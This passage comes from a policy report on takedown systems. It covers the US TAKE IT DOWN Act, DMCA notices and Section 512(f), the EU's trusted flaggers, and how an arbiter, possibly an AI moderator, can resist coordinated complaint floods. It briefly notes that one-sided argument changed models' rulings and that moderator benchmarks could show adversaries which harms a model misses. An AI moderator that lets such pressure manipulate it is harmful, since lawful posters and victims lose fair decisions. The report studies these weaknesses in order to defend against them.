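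Prosecutors have moved faster than the FTC. By mid-June the Justice Department had announced its first conviction and seized two domains that published forged images, according to law firm WilmerHale's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026). Cole (2026) reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included threatening numerous victims with violence. The Act's maximum is two years for an offence against an adult and three for one against a child, so the sentence must also reflect other crimes or several counts.

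The FTC was still inviting reports in late September, in its notice *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It doesn't appear to have sued a platform or published the number of complaints, and no documented case of someone misusing the Act seems to be public. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because platforms have had to run the procedure only since May and a poster may never learn why an image disappeared.

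Platforms have the missing figures. *Hey Platforms* asked them to publish how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse, and which companies send requests on victims' behalf. The first full half-year under the Act ends on 31 December 2026.

### The objections and the replies

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the fines and the immunity push platforms towards removal. She fears false requests against trans people, sex workers and political speech, and expects enforcement to be lenient towards platforms close to the administration. President Trump gave critics a reason to worry when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, saying nobody was treated worse online.

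EFF also warned that companies might abandon encryption to check what users send, since the Act exempts email but not messaging services. It would rather Congress build on the laws in 48 states that EFF says already make spreading such images a crime.

Supporters of a removal duty reply that punishing the person who posted an image doesn't take it offline. The Regulatory Review notes that the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron has long argued for both criminal penalties and stronger incentives for platforms to act. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour rule through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill.

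The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left out a counter-notice on purpose, to spare victims a second ordeal. Under the copyright procedure, an abusive former partner could use a counter-notice to restore a nude photograph if the victim couldn't afford a federal lawsuit. This is a good reason not to copy the copyright rule, but a weaker reason to deny the poster any hearing, because the image could stay offline while somebody considered the objection.

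The Act is easier to misuse when platforms don't look at the reported content. A moderator or model can reject a request against a written criticism of the president in seconds, because the criticism contains no intimate image. But looking doesn't protect a sex worker from a false request against their lawful pictures, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication. A signature typed into a web form doesn't prove that the request came from that person, either.

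### A rule for the time before anyone knows

An arbiter that needs time to check a complaint still has to decide where the item stays in the meantime. Let P be the chance that the item is unlawful. W is the harm an unlawful item does while the arbiter checks, counting only what a later removal can't undo. T is the harm of taking down a lawful item for the same period, counting only what restoring it can't undo. The arbiter should remove the item at once if

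P × W > (1 − P) × T

or, rearranged, if

P > T / (W + T).

This has the same form as the platform's own removal threshold, but it counts the harm to victims, posters and readers instead of the platform's losses.

If both harms grow steadily with time, a check that takes twice as long doubles both and leaves the threshold unchanged, so a faster check reduces the harm without changing the decision. Speed matters more when most of the harm comes early. If people save most copies of a newly posted image on the first day, a platform that removes it in the 47th hour meets the Act's deadline but prevents little of the copying.

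The table applies the rule to four cases, with invented harms on a common scale.

| Item | W, harm of waiting | T, harm of temporary removal | Threshold | P, chance it is unlawful | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image, reported as non-consensual | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 80% | Remove at once |
| Complete copy of a film on release day | 500 | 100 | 17% | 99% | Remove at once |
| Restaurant review, reported as fake | 1 | 1 | 50% | Unknown | Ask the reviewer first |
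| Election-week report that a candidate calls false | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% | 10% | Leave up and check |

For an intimate image, immediate removal is right as long as more than about 2 percent of requests are valid, because leaving up an image that should come down does far more harm than wrongly removing one. The estimate most open to dispute is T, the harm of a wrongful removal. For a performer who earns a living from such pictures, the harm of a few days offline might be 200 instead of 20, which raises the threshold to 17 percent. Closing the whole account would raise T much further.

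For the film, the decision depends mainly on P, which matching software can estimate well. An upload that matches the whole film is almost certainly unlawful unless the uploader has a licence. If P is 99 percent, removal would be right even if W were only 2, so the release date hardly matters. A critic's ten-minute review with short clips might have a P of 10 percent, a W of 5 because the clips don't replace the film, and a T of 50 because a review loses its audience after opening weekend. The threshold would then be 91 percent, so the review should stay up.

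One false restaurant review among 200 does little damage in a week, and diners lose little if an honest one disappears for a week. The rule therefore depends on P, which nobody knows before the reviewer answers. Either mistake is small, so the arbiter can leave the review up and ask. If a bar with ten reviews receives 30 one-star reviews overnight, W is much larger and the sudden rush is evidence that they are fake, so immediate removal makes sense.

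In the election report case, both harms are large and neither can be undone after the vote. T is larger in the table because a candidate can publicly deny a false report, while voters can't respond to a report they never see. Someone who thinks a fabricated scandal does more damage than a suppressed true one would set a lower threshold for removal, but if P is 10 percent, the report stays up unless W is more than nine times T. P has to be estimated from the publisher's record and the evidence in the report, because a candidate has reason to deny true reports as well as false ones.

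In September 2023 the public-access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube three copyright notices against 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who had posted excerpts from the station's recordings of city meetings. YouTube removed the videos and disabled the whole channel days before a local election, according to *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026). Gedlu writes for EFF, which represents the channel.

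A week's delay would have done the station very little harm. If W was 1 and T was 100, YouTube should have left the videos up unless it was more than 99 percent sure that they infringed. US copyright law doesn't apply that test. Its counter-notice procedure takes at least ten business days, so it can't restore a video in time if the notice arrives in the last week of a campaign. The channel sued the station over the notices and lost. According to Gedlu, the court held that a sender's sincere belief in the infringement is enough, even if that belief is unreasonable. EFF plans to appeal.

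The tactic may not be rare. In an opinion article, *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) accuses politicians of using copyright notices to remove critical news from search results.

### Temporary, less visible or gone

The rule holds only if a temporary removal ends without the poster having to act. Suppose an honest review is worth 1 point a week to readers for a year. Google takes it down and restores it after a week only if the reviewer appeals, and nine in ten never do. The expected harm of removing it is then about 47 points instead of 1, and the threshold for removal rises from 50 to 98 percent. The Take It Down Act has the same gap because it doesn't require platforms to reconsider removals. Removing most intimate images would still be right with a much larger T, but the minister's photograph is a closer call.

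A platform can also leave an item online and show it to fewer people, for instance by not recommending it. If this prevents 60 percent of the harm an unlawful item would do but removes 60 percent of a lawful item's value, the result lies between keeping and removing the item, so one of those two is at least as good. Reducing visibility is worthwhile only when it prevents a larger share of the harm than of the value. Demoting an intimate image usually does not meet this condition, because the people whose opinion the victim fears most may already have the link or search for her by name.

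A notice beside the item can do less harm than removing the item or leaving it alone. Suppose that a link to the candidate's denial prevents 40 percent of the harm of a false election report and reduces the value of a true one by 5 percent. With the harms in the table, the notice is the best choice when P is between 20 and 76 percent. Below 20 percent, the platform should leave the report alone, and above 76 percent, removal does less harm.

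Permanent removal needs a separate decision, because the harms on both sides then last for as long as people would have seen the item, and because the evidence can change the answer. If an arbiter hid a picture at a P of 5 percent because waiting was dangerous, it should put the picture back if P is still 5 percent after the check and the poster stands to lose a year's income.

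## How can an arbiter keep the number of complaints from deciding the outcome?

The rule for removing an item at once depends on P, the chance that the item is unlawful. Complainants can't change the item, but they can send more complaints, and an arbiter that treats each one as fresh evidence will keep raising its estimate of P. A design that resists this has seven steps:

1. Merge complaints about the same item into one case and judge it once.
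2. Look for complaints that one group coordinated.
3. Weigh the sender's record.
4. Ask the complainant for evidence that somebody can check.
5. Look for the case that the poster hasn't made.
6. Where evidence is still missing, apply a default fixed in advance.
7. Limit automatic decisions per sender and pass uncertain cases to people.

Platforms and researchers have tried most of these methods separately, and each one disadvantages someone. An invented case shows how they work together. A tenant in Leipzig posts a video of mould in a rented flat, and the platform receives 60 complaints in one weekend. In 55 of them, the complainant says the video is false and harms the landlord. Four complainants say the piano music infringes copyright. The last complaint comes from the building's caretaker, whose face is visible for ten seconds and who never agreed to appear.

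### One case per item

The arbiter puts all 60 complaints into one case and sorts them by what they allege. They raise three questions, one about whether the video is true, one about the music and one about the caretaker's face, and the arbiter answers each once. Anyone who later complains that the video is false gets the existing answer, unless they add something new, such as a surveyor's report.

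Judging each claim once, however many messages repeat it, removes the benefit of rewording a weak complaint and sending it again. If a model wrongly accepts one weak complaint in ten, ten independent rewordings have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Judging the claim once keeps that chance at 10 percent. It also helps the caretaker, whose complaint becomes one of three questions instead of one of 60 messages.

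The DSA has a similar rule for a later stage. In the Council of the European Union's text, a platform may refuse to take a dispute to an outside body if a dispute about the same item on the same grounds is already resolved. The platform must still send a decision on the initial complaints to everyone who left contact details. Each of them may appeal, so the platform would have to merge the appeals as well.

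The drawback is that a first mistake lasts longer, because repeated complaints would normally give the arbiter another chance to catch an unlawful item it missed. If the arbiter misses one unlawful item in ten, one appeal to a different reviewer cuts the misses to about one in 100, provided the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. The appeal also raises a weak complaint's chance of success from 10 to 19 percent.

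Merging complaints shouldn't discard real testimony. If 30 customers each report that a shop took their money and sent nothing, each report is new evidence because it describes a separate order. The number of complaints can also reasonably affect how soon the arbiter looks at an item, because a post that many people report may be one that many people are seeing.

### Complaints that arrive together

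An arbiter that relies on testimony needs to know whether 30 accounts belong to 30 people. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Zhang et al., 2024) notes that some people flag posts to express a political objection, to work with a group to get a post punished, or to pursue a personal vendetta.

Timing is one clue to whether complaints come from separate people. Suppose videos on this platform usually draw one complaint per 1,000 views, but 52 of the 55 complaints about false content arrived within 40 minutes, when only 900 people had watched. The comparison with views matters because a video that suddenly becomes popular also draws a burst of complaints, and those come from separate people.

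Wording has become a weak clue that accounts are connected, but their past behaviour is harder to disguise. If two accounts have each reported ten posts out of 100,000, only about one such pair in 1,000 would share a post by chance. Two accounts that share eight are almost certainly connected, though they may only follow the same page.

There is little research on this. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), which studies accounts that post together, describes the knowledge and tools for studying coordinated behaviour as limited, and suggests that the traits of coordinated accounts could help train detectors. Outside researchers have even less to work with when studying complaints, which are mostly private.

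Coordinated complaints may be sincere, and an anti-racism group that asks its members to report a post may be right about it. The arbiter should therefore count the group as one complainant and still consider whether the complaint is correct. If it mistakes unconnected people for a group, it still judges the item properly and loses only the extra weight of their separate testimony. Rejecting coordinated complaints outright would also let someone who posted unlawful material protect it by getting friends to send identical complaints.

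Complaints can also mislead when nobody has coordinated them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to report statements as false when those statements went against their own politics, even if they were accurate. Many honest users can therefore make the same mistake independently, and a check for coordination would not catch it. A lack of complaints doesn't show that content is harmless either. The same study cites a 2023 figure from the British regulator Ofcom that only 20 percent of UK internet users had reported the last harmful thing they came across.

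### The sender's record

The sender record is the share of a complainant's past complaints that proved right when checked. The raw share is misleading for people who complain rarely, because someone who was right three times out of three would outrank a firm that was right 950 times in 1,000. The usual remedy is to give everyone the same imaginary history, here 8 right in 10, and add the real one to it:

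score = (8 + complaints that proved right) / (10 + complaints checked)

If each sender's record starts with 10 imaginary complaints, 8 of them correct, a sender who was right 3 times in 3 scores 11/13, or 85 percent. One who was right 450 times in 1,000 scores 458/1,010, or 45 percent. The imaginary complaints lower the first score from 100 percent to 85 percent and barely change the second.

Suppose the sender at 45 percent is an agency the Leipzig landlord hired to get the video deleted. It can abandon its account and open another, which starts at 80 percent. Starting new accounts at 2 right in 10 would make this pointless, but it would also lower the scores of honest newcomers.

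| Checked history | Score if new accounts start at 8 in 10 | Score if they start at 2 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (new account) | 80% | 20% |
| 3 right of 3 | 85% | 38% |
| 6 right of 6 | 88% | 50% |
| 30 right of 30 | 95% | 80% |
| 450 right of 1,000 | 45% | 45% |

With the lower starting score, the caretaker scores 20 percent and would need 30 correct complaints in a row to reach 80 percent. Most people will never make 30 complaints, and someone reporting an intimate image may make only one.

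A newcomer's starting score should match how often newcomers turn out to be right, measured separately for each kind of complaint. Some evidence supports a generous start. The question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers had human inspectors check reports but did not penalize users for false ones. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) nevertheless concluded that an item reported there very probably broke the rules. It based this on the correlation between the number of reports a user sent and the number upheld, which was 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would be just as high if every user were right three times in ten. The study also predates AI-written complaints, which for a time cut the share of correct reports at the software project curl by more than two-thirds.

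A platform could tie records to verified identities, so that nobody could escape their record by opening a new account. But people who report abuse may have good reason to stay anonymous. Participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) who objected to posts publicly before flagging them often received threatening messages. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has said that platforms should not have to identify people who report illegal content unless strictly necessary. Charging for complaints would also make new accounts expensive, but it would burden honest newcomers.

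### Where the record comes from

The score is only as accurate as the checks it is based on. Suppose the platform removed everything in the agency's 1,000 complaints and counted each removal as correct unless the poster got it reversed. If 5 percent of the 550 wronged posters contest and 67 percent of those win, the platform would learn of about 18 mistakes, and the agency's score would be 98 percent instead of 45. Senders could then raise their scores by complaining about people who don't contest removals. Checking a random 50 of the 1,000 complaints would estimate the agency's accuracy to within about 14 percentage points, which is enough to tell 45 percent from 98.

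An arbiter with reliable checks can learn a lot even from hostile users. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017) tested an algorithm called Detective, which estimates how each user's flags relate to the truth. Detective performed nearly as well as a comparison program that was given the correct answers, and it still worked when most users were adversaries. If someone flags 60 percent of true stories and 10 percent of fake ones, each of their flags cuts the odds that a story is fake by a factor of six. But this works only when hostile users keep their accounts and behave consistently, so the algorithm can't learn from an adversary who opens a new account each week.

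Even an accurate score for the sender shouldn't decide the case when the arbiter can read the item. Suppose a sender with a score of 85 percent complains about a post, and a check that is right nine times in ten finds the post lawful. Combining the score with the check still leaves a 39 percent chance that the post is unlawful, so an arbiter with a low threshold would remove it because of the sender's record. A sender could also build up a score on easy cases and then use it to support a dishonest complaint. After 1,000 correct notices against pirate sites, a firm would score 99.8 percent when it complained about a newspaper. Keeping separate records for each kind of complaint partly prevents this. The record is most useful for deciding how closely to check a complaint, though leaving it out of the verdict makes the verdict slightly less accurate.

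YouTube uses complainants' records mainly to control access to its copyright tools. Anyone can fill in its public copyright form, and one accepted request is enough to use a tool that finds copies of the removed video. According to YouTube's *Transparency Report*, the main test for stronger tools is a history of complete and valid requests. In the second half of 2021, more than 2.5 million channels had access to the copy-finding tool, and about 9,000 partners had access to Content ID.

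In the second half of 2023, YouTube's reviewers rejected 6.17 percent of requests through the public form as probable abuse, 0.96 percent through the middle tool, and none through a form for large rights holders. Restricting access seems to keep out many dishonest senders, though evidently not the copyright trolls in Content ID. The rates may also differ because reviewers are less suspicious of established firms.

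Restricting access also favours large companies. In practice, only film studios, record labels, collecting societies and specialist service providers met the criteria for Content ID, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first copyright transparency report 2021* (2022). A photographer who has had two pictures stolen can't build a long record, however honest she is.

### Trusted flaggers and suspended senders

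The DSA gives good senders of notices a legal status, that of trusted flagger. By 6 November 2026, national regulators had recognised 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy firms (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules*). Their notices get priority, but platforms still have to judge whether the content is illegal (European Commission, 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines*). The status covers only the flagger's area of expertise. Flaggers must publish a yearly count of their notices and of what platforms did with them. If a platform reports that a flagger has sent many inaccurate notices, the regulator can open an investigation, which suspends the flagger's status until it ends.

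Getting trusted flagger status takes time and staff. For *There is literally zero funding*, Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed representatives of seven trusted flaggers. One organisation had spent six to seven months and more than 200 hours on its application, and the work brought in no extra money. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, complains that consumer organisations are barely represented among trusted flaggers and wants simpler applications. Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1 percent of the notices that very large platforms receive, so even with a perfect list of them, the arbiter would still have to assess almost every sender itself.

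Platforms also run their own schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a study for the Commission found 47 voluntary schemes, which often chose members by reputation. The German digital industry association BVDW (2026) suggests that regulators could make recognition of private applicants depend on the proven quality of their notices, to limit error-prone mass complaints. This proposal comes closer to judging senders by their record, though an organisation that has never sent notices would have none to assess.

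In their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), two free-speech organisations warn that platforms that prioritise trusted flaggers' claims may also examine them less thoroughly. They are especially worried that platforms might treat police notices as orders, without the safeguards that come with a real order.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek trusted-flagger status and be able to ask national authorities for removal orders. Jahangir notes that the Commission's own draft guidelines advise against combining the status with the power to issue such orders. Frontex would only request orders, but 28 rights groups expect platforms to treat its notices as orders anyway.

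According to CADE's *The Global Network Initiative calls for tighter safeguards for government-trusted flaggers*, the Global Network Initiative, an organisation that works on free expression and privacy, wants platforms to publish separate figures for how many notices they accept from government flaggers and from other flaggers. Those figures would show differences in treatment, but a high acceptance rate could mean either accurate notices or careless checks.

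Before it suspends a sender under Article 23, a platform must consider the number of manifestly unfounded complaints, their share of the total, how serious they were and, where it can tell, the sender's intention. Number and share can support different conclusions, because a firm the size of Link-Busters can make millions of mistakes with a tiny error rate, while someone who sends only two complaints, both manifestly unfounded, has an error rate of 100%.

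A complaint can be wrong without being manifestly unfounded, so the agency with a 45 percent record might not be suspended. Platforms must publish how many senders they suspend for manifestly unfounded complaints. YouTube says it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools.

### Evidence that somebody can check

In the Leipzig case, the arbiter now asks the agency which statement in the video is false and what evidence shows that. A repair invoice for that flat would help, and it would help more if an honest complainant could produce one much more easily than a dishonest one could.

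Suppose 60 percent of honest complainants can supply such a document and only 5 percent of dishonest ones can. Supplying it multiplies the odds that the complaint is right by 12, which raises a 50 percent probability to 92 percent. Failing to supply it lowers the probability only to 30 percent, because many honest people lack paperwork. If image software lets half of the dishonest complainants forge an invoice, supplying one raises the probability from 50 to just 55 percent.

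The arbiter should prefer evidence it can check against a source the complainant doesn't control, such as a public register, the platform's own upload dates, or a reply from a company's official email address. YouTube's list of typical abusers includes impersonators, who give a false name or address, and backdaters, who pretend to have made something earlier than they did. An upload date exposes a backdater if the real creator posted the work on the same platform first.

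Sometimes the platform has better evidence than the complainant, because a harasser can send threats, delete them and deny everything. *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) proposes that platforms keep deleted posts for a set time, such as six months. The victim would point to particular posts, and if the platform confirmed that at least one documents the abuse, it would issue a signed certificate. Victims would then not have to collect proof in advance. The drawback is that platforms would also keep posts that innocent users thought they had deleted.

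Asking for evidence slows complaints down, and in the EU the arbiter can't make complaining too difficult. Meta had to promise the Commission easily accessible reporting tools, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The arbiter should accept the complaint first and ask for evidence afterwards, only when it could change the result. A report of a swastika, for example, can be decided without an invoice.

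### The case the poster hasn't made

So far the arbiter has heard only from people who want the video gone, and one-sided argument did change models' rulings in Suttle and Lillis's tests. Before deciding, the arbiter should therefore look for whatever the poster could say:

- the context around the item, such as a caption, a quotation or an earlier post in the same exchange
- a licence, whether in the video's description or on the site where the material came from
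- public-domain status, for old works and for material that nobody owns
- the item's own detail, such as a date, a place or a visible document

The Leipzig video shows the house number and a humidity meter on the wall. Its description names the pianist as the tenant's daughter and the piece as a Bach prelude. Nobody owns the composition, and if the daughter made the recording, a software match with someone else's performance is a mistake. A few minutes' search could also have shown that the Bulgarian song Samantha Shokin recorded was a folk song.

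An AI arbiter could do this by asking a model, in separate requests, to write the best case for the complainant and the best case for the poster. In a third request, the model decides after reading both cases, and in a fourth it decides again with their order swapped. Using the same model for both cases reduces the advantage of a complainant with a better writer. This takes about four times as many requests but still costs only cents at current prices. The model might invent a defence, so every fact in the poster's case should cite a source the arbiter can open and read.

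YouTube asks some complainants to confirm that they have considered fair use and leaves the video up if the answer is inadequate. In one example it gives, a company wanted to remove a video that used excerpts from the company's own commercial to criticise it. Such cases made up 0.42 percent of public-form requests in the second half of 2023, and 0.06 percent of requests through each of the two restricted tools. Urban and colleagues saw possible fair use in 7.3 percent of the search requests they sampled from 2013. The two groups contain different material and not every possible fair use is an actual one, but the gap suggests that YouTube rarely asks the question.

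An arbiter can't find private facts by searching, such as whether two people agreed a licence by email or whether a patient really visited a surgeon. It has to ask the poster, and some posters won't reply. When a poster appeals, the complainant may be the one who doesn't reply, perhaps because they are a victim who can't face going through the dispute again. The arbiter should then look just as hard for evidence on the complainant's side.

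### When the evidence never arrives

It may never become clear whether the Leipzig mould came from a leaking wall or from a tenant who never opened a window. When the cause can't be established, the default outcome decides the case. If the platform sets that default in advance for each kind of harm, neither 60 complaints nor one eloquent complaint can change it.

The thresholds for interim removal suggest whether an item should stay up while the arbiter checks. If a fact is still missing after the check, the final default should also depend on who could most easily have supplied it.

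| Complaint | Missing fact | Who could most easily supply it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate image posted without consent | Whether the person agreed | The poster | Stays down |
| Complete copy of a film | Whether the uploader has a licence | The uploader | Stays down |
| Short clip that somebody claims to own | Whether the complainant owns it | The complainant | Stays up |
| Critical review or video | Whether the criticism is fair | Often nobody | Stays up |

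In Content ID, YouTube already decides by default against rights holders who don't answer a query about a suspect reference file. It removes the file, and the claims based on it lapse.

A badly chosen default ruling can reward the side that withholds evidence. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe says platforms are unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, so it cannot review those decisions independently. If the platform's decision stood whenever the content was missing, the platform could win by not sending it.

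Publishing the defaults also shows people how to exploit them. If critical reviews stay up unless someone disproves them, a competitor can post ten invented ones about a bar that has no records of its cash customers and so can't disprove them. The arbiter needs an exception for sudden bursts of reviews, just as it checks for bursts of complaints. German platforms also can't always leave a challenged review up, because the courts require them to block it when the reviewer doesn't answer the challenge.

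### Limits on the machine

The last step is to limit how many complaints from one sender the arbiter decides without a person. Suppose the arbiter decides the first 20 a day automatically and holds the rest until somebody has checked a sample. That would suit the Leipzig agency but not Link-Busters, which sent Google nearly nine million requests a day in 2025, so the limit has to be higher for senders with a record of accurate complaints. Even then, if a person checked 300 of one day's requests at random and found no mistakes, the error rate would almost certainly be below 1 percent, but that could still mean nearly 90,000 mistaken requests that day.

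Crude limits on how much can be reported at once hurt honest senders. Sekwenz and colleagues spoke to one trusted flagger who could report only 10 links at a time on one platform, through a page that expired after an hour. Another had to split its reports to Meta into batches of 20. These organisations already had more work than their staff could handle, and capping batch size does not test whether the reports are accurate.

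The arbiter should also refer cases it is unsure about to people, which requires a well-calibrated model, one that is right nine times in ten on the decisions it rates as 90 percent certain. An overconfident model refers too few cases, so people never see its worst mistakes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares AI moderators by their verdicts and stated confidence on items from seven public tests, and reports each test separately because overall accuracy can hide particular failures. It also acknowledges that such results could show an adversary which kinds of harm a moderator tends to miss.

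Human reviewers are easier to overwhelm than software. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of Wikipedia, notes that communities often can't find enough moderators to review all activity. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 complaints a day and sends the 5 percent with low-confidence model scores to human reviewers. At five minutes each, those 5,000 cases keep about 52 people busy. If a flooder adds 100,000 borderline complaints a day and about half of them get low-confidence scores, the platform needs about 570 reviewers.

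A daily limit of 20 human reviews per sender would bring the number back to about 54 if the flood came from ten accounts. If it came from 2,500 accounts, the limit would achieve nothing unless the earlier steps had linked those accounts. Cases that nobody has time to review should get the default outcome for their kind of harm. If the platform removed those posts instead, anyone could get a lawful post taken down by swamping the reviewers.

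How much human review a platform can afford depends on its size. Automattic says in *EU Notices of Illegal Content* that its staff review every notice before it makes a decision, which is manageable for a host with modest numbers. Large platforms have much more to review. Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in roughly the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 percent, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken about 4,000 people working full-time for two years. The largest companies together could afford that, but it would cover only contested decisions.

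Reviewers also have to spend some of their time randomly checking uncontested cases, because sender records depend on these checks. In a busy week, managers will be tempted to cut this work first, since no complainant or poster is waiting for the result.

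## Can the cost of complaining and the cost of defending be brought closer together?

An arbiter can merge complaints and check senders' records only after complaints arrive. Changing the costs of complaining and defending affects how many complaints arrive and how many posters answer them. Penalties and fees make complaining more costly, while simpler objection procedures and free appeals make defending a post easier.

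### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a false complaint earns its sender €200, perhaps because a rival's listing disappears, and costs €1 to send. Let q be the chance that somebody shows the complaint to be false, in which case the sender gains nothing and pays a penalty F. On average the complaint still pays if

(1 − q) × 200 − 1 > q × F

so a penalty deters it only if it exceeds

((1 − q) × 200 − 1) / q.

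In the example of 10,000 unwelcome posts, 5 percent of wronged posters contested and 67 percent of those won. If false complaints come to light only when a poster wins a contest, q is 3.35 percent.

| Chance that somebody exposes a false complaint | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 1% | €19,700 |
| 3.35% | about €5,740 |
| 10% | €1,790 |
| 50% | €198 |
| 90% | about €21 |

A very large penalty also deters honest complaints. Suppose an honest complaint is worth €200 to its sender too, and a careless reviewer wrongly judges it false 4 percent of the time. With a penalty of €5,740, the sender would lose an average of €230 in penalties and gain an average of €192, so the sender is better off not complaining. With a penalty of €250, the average loss falls to €10.

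So it is usually better to raise q than F, and a platform can raise q itself. If a moderator paid €20 an hour spends five minutes checking each of a random tenth of complaints, the checks cost about 17 cents per complaint received and cut the necessary penalty to €1,790 or less. Mass senders are easier to catch. Someone who sends 100 false complaints has a 97 percent chance of having at least one detected, even if the chance for each is only 3.35 percent. If the platform then reopened the other 99, the sender would lose most of the gains without paying any fine. This would not work if the sender spread the complaints over 100 accounts, unless the platform could link the accounts.

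Penalties don't have to be fines. But suspending abusive senders requires detecting them, just as fining them does, and Google's public count of removed reviews also penalizes justified complaints.

### Why Section 512(f) deters so little

Since 1998, Section 512(f) of US copyright law has made anyone who knowingly misrepresents something material in a notice or counter-notice liable for the damages, costs and lawyers' fees of the people harmed. But the poster has to find the sender, sue, and prove that the sender knew the claim was false. If one false notice in 1,000 led to an award, the award would need to be about €198,800 to deter the €200 fraud.

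In the leading case, Stephanie Lenz sued Universal Music in 2007 after it had her home video of her dancing toddler taken down over the song in the background. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that a sender must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it judged the sender's belief by what the sender actually thought, not by what a reasonable person would have thought. Lenz could also have won by proving wilful blindness, meaning that Universal suspected the video was fair use and avoided finding out. The court found no evidence that Universal had been aware of a high probability of fair use, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*.

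A sender therefore has to consider fair use, but may meet that requirement even if the consideration is brief and the conclusion wrong. The court that ruled against Channel 781, the volunteer journalists in Waltham, read the law this way, and Gedlu argues that considering fair use could become a formality.

One good reason for leniency is that a stricter test would make a photographer liable for misjudging fair use, a mistake that judges also make. The judge who dissented in part in *Lenz* proposed a middle course, under which a sender who knows that it doesn't know whether its statement is true counts as having lied knowingly. That rule would cover a firm that sends thousands of notices without looking at the pages, but not a person who looked and got it wrong. Courts may be moving in that direction. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared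 to Takedown Notices?* (2026) reports that after 20 years of demanding actual knowledge, courts have become more open to claims of wilful blindness.

Plaintiffs still rarely win, and usually only when the defendant doesn't turn up. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* (2025) describes eight such default judgments over false counter-notices. The plaintiff, a firm that enforces copyright in storm videos, asked for $2,500 to $12,500 in each case. It couldn't show that the counter-notices had caused any loss, because YouTube hadn't put the videos back. The court awarded $1 per counter-notice, or $16 in all. In another default case in the same month, a court awarded $12,000 in damages and $34,000 in legal fees over false takedown notices. One plaintiff who lost had to pay the other side $91,000.

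Some plaintiffs have done better. *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2024) reports that the games company Bungie won a ruling against a man who had posed as its employee and sent 96 false notices after Bungie took down his video. Bungie could afford the lawsuit, and the impersonation made it easy to prove that he knew the notices were false, but few wronged posters have either advantage.

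One court has ruled that Section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims to own the work. Lying about the authority to send a notice is perjury, but *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2025) notes that nobody has ever been prosecuted for it. Where courts follow the Section 512(f) ruling, a copyright troll who invents ownership risks less than a song's real owner who falsely claims infringement.

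### A cheaper court

Congress created the Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal that opened in June 2022, to make small copyright disputes affordable. Filing costs $40, plus $60 if the case goes ahead, and nobody needs a lawyer. The Board can award up to $30,000, but a claimant challenging a takedown notice must still show that the sender actually knew the statement in it was false.

By the end of 2025, people had filed 301 misrepresentation claims with the Copyright Claims Board, some of them about counter-notices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *CASE Act Report*. The Board had made only 43 final decisions on claims of all kinds, so at most one in seven misrepresentation claims can have succeeded, and the real share is probably much lower. Settlements may have helped some of the other claimants. Contested cases took about 20 months on average.

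According to the Copyright Claims Board's *CCB Statistics and FAQs* (2026), the Board had received 1,920 claims by March 2026. It dismissed 787 at its first review and another 272 because the claimant hadn't filed valid proof of delivering the papers. It had made 47 decisions, 22 of them by default. Another 168 cases ended because the other side opted out. Participation is voluntary, so a dishonest sender can do the same, and the poster would then have to sue in federal court. The Board also can't hear claims against people outside the United States, so a poster couldn't use it against someone like the T-shirt sellers in Google's lawsuit.

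The average award in the Board's standard cases was about $3,840. By the penalty formula, an award of that size would deter a false notice worth $200 only if about one in 20 such notices led to an award. In comments on the Board's performance, Re:Create, a coalition that favours looser copyright rules, put the Board's total payouts over about two years at roughly $75,000. The Copyright Office replies that such sums overlook the settlements that pending claims encourage, and there were 155 settlements by March 2026. Its reply is a fair point about infringement claims, but the figures don't show how many settlements compensated posters.

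The Board can also make a party that acts in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. It first did so in July 2026, according to Plagiarism Today's *Copyright Claims Board Awards Attorneys' Fees to Respondent* (2026). It awarded $900 in a dispute between two companies that both sold unlicensed golf goods based on the film *Happy Gilmore*.

### Fees and deposits

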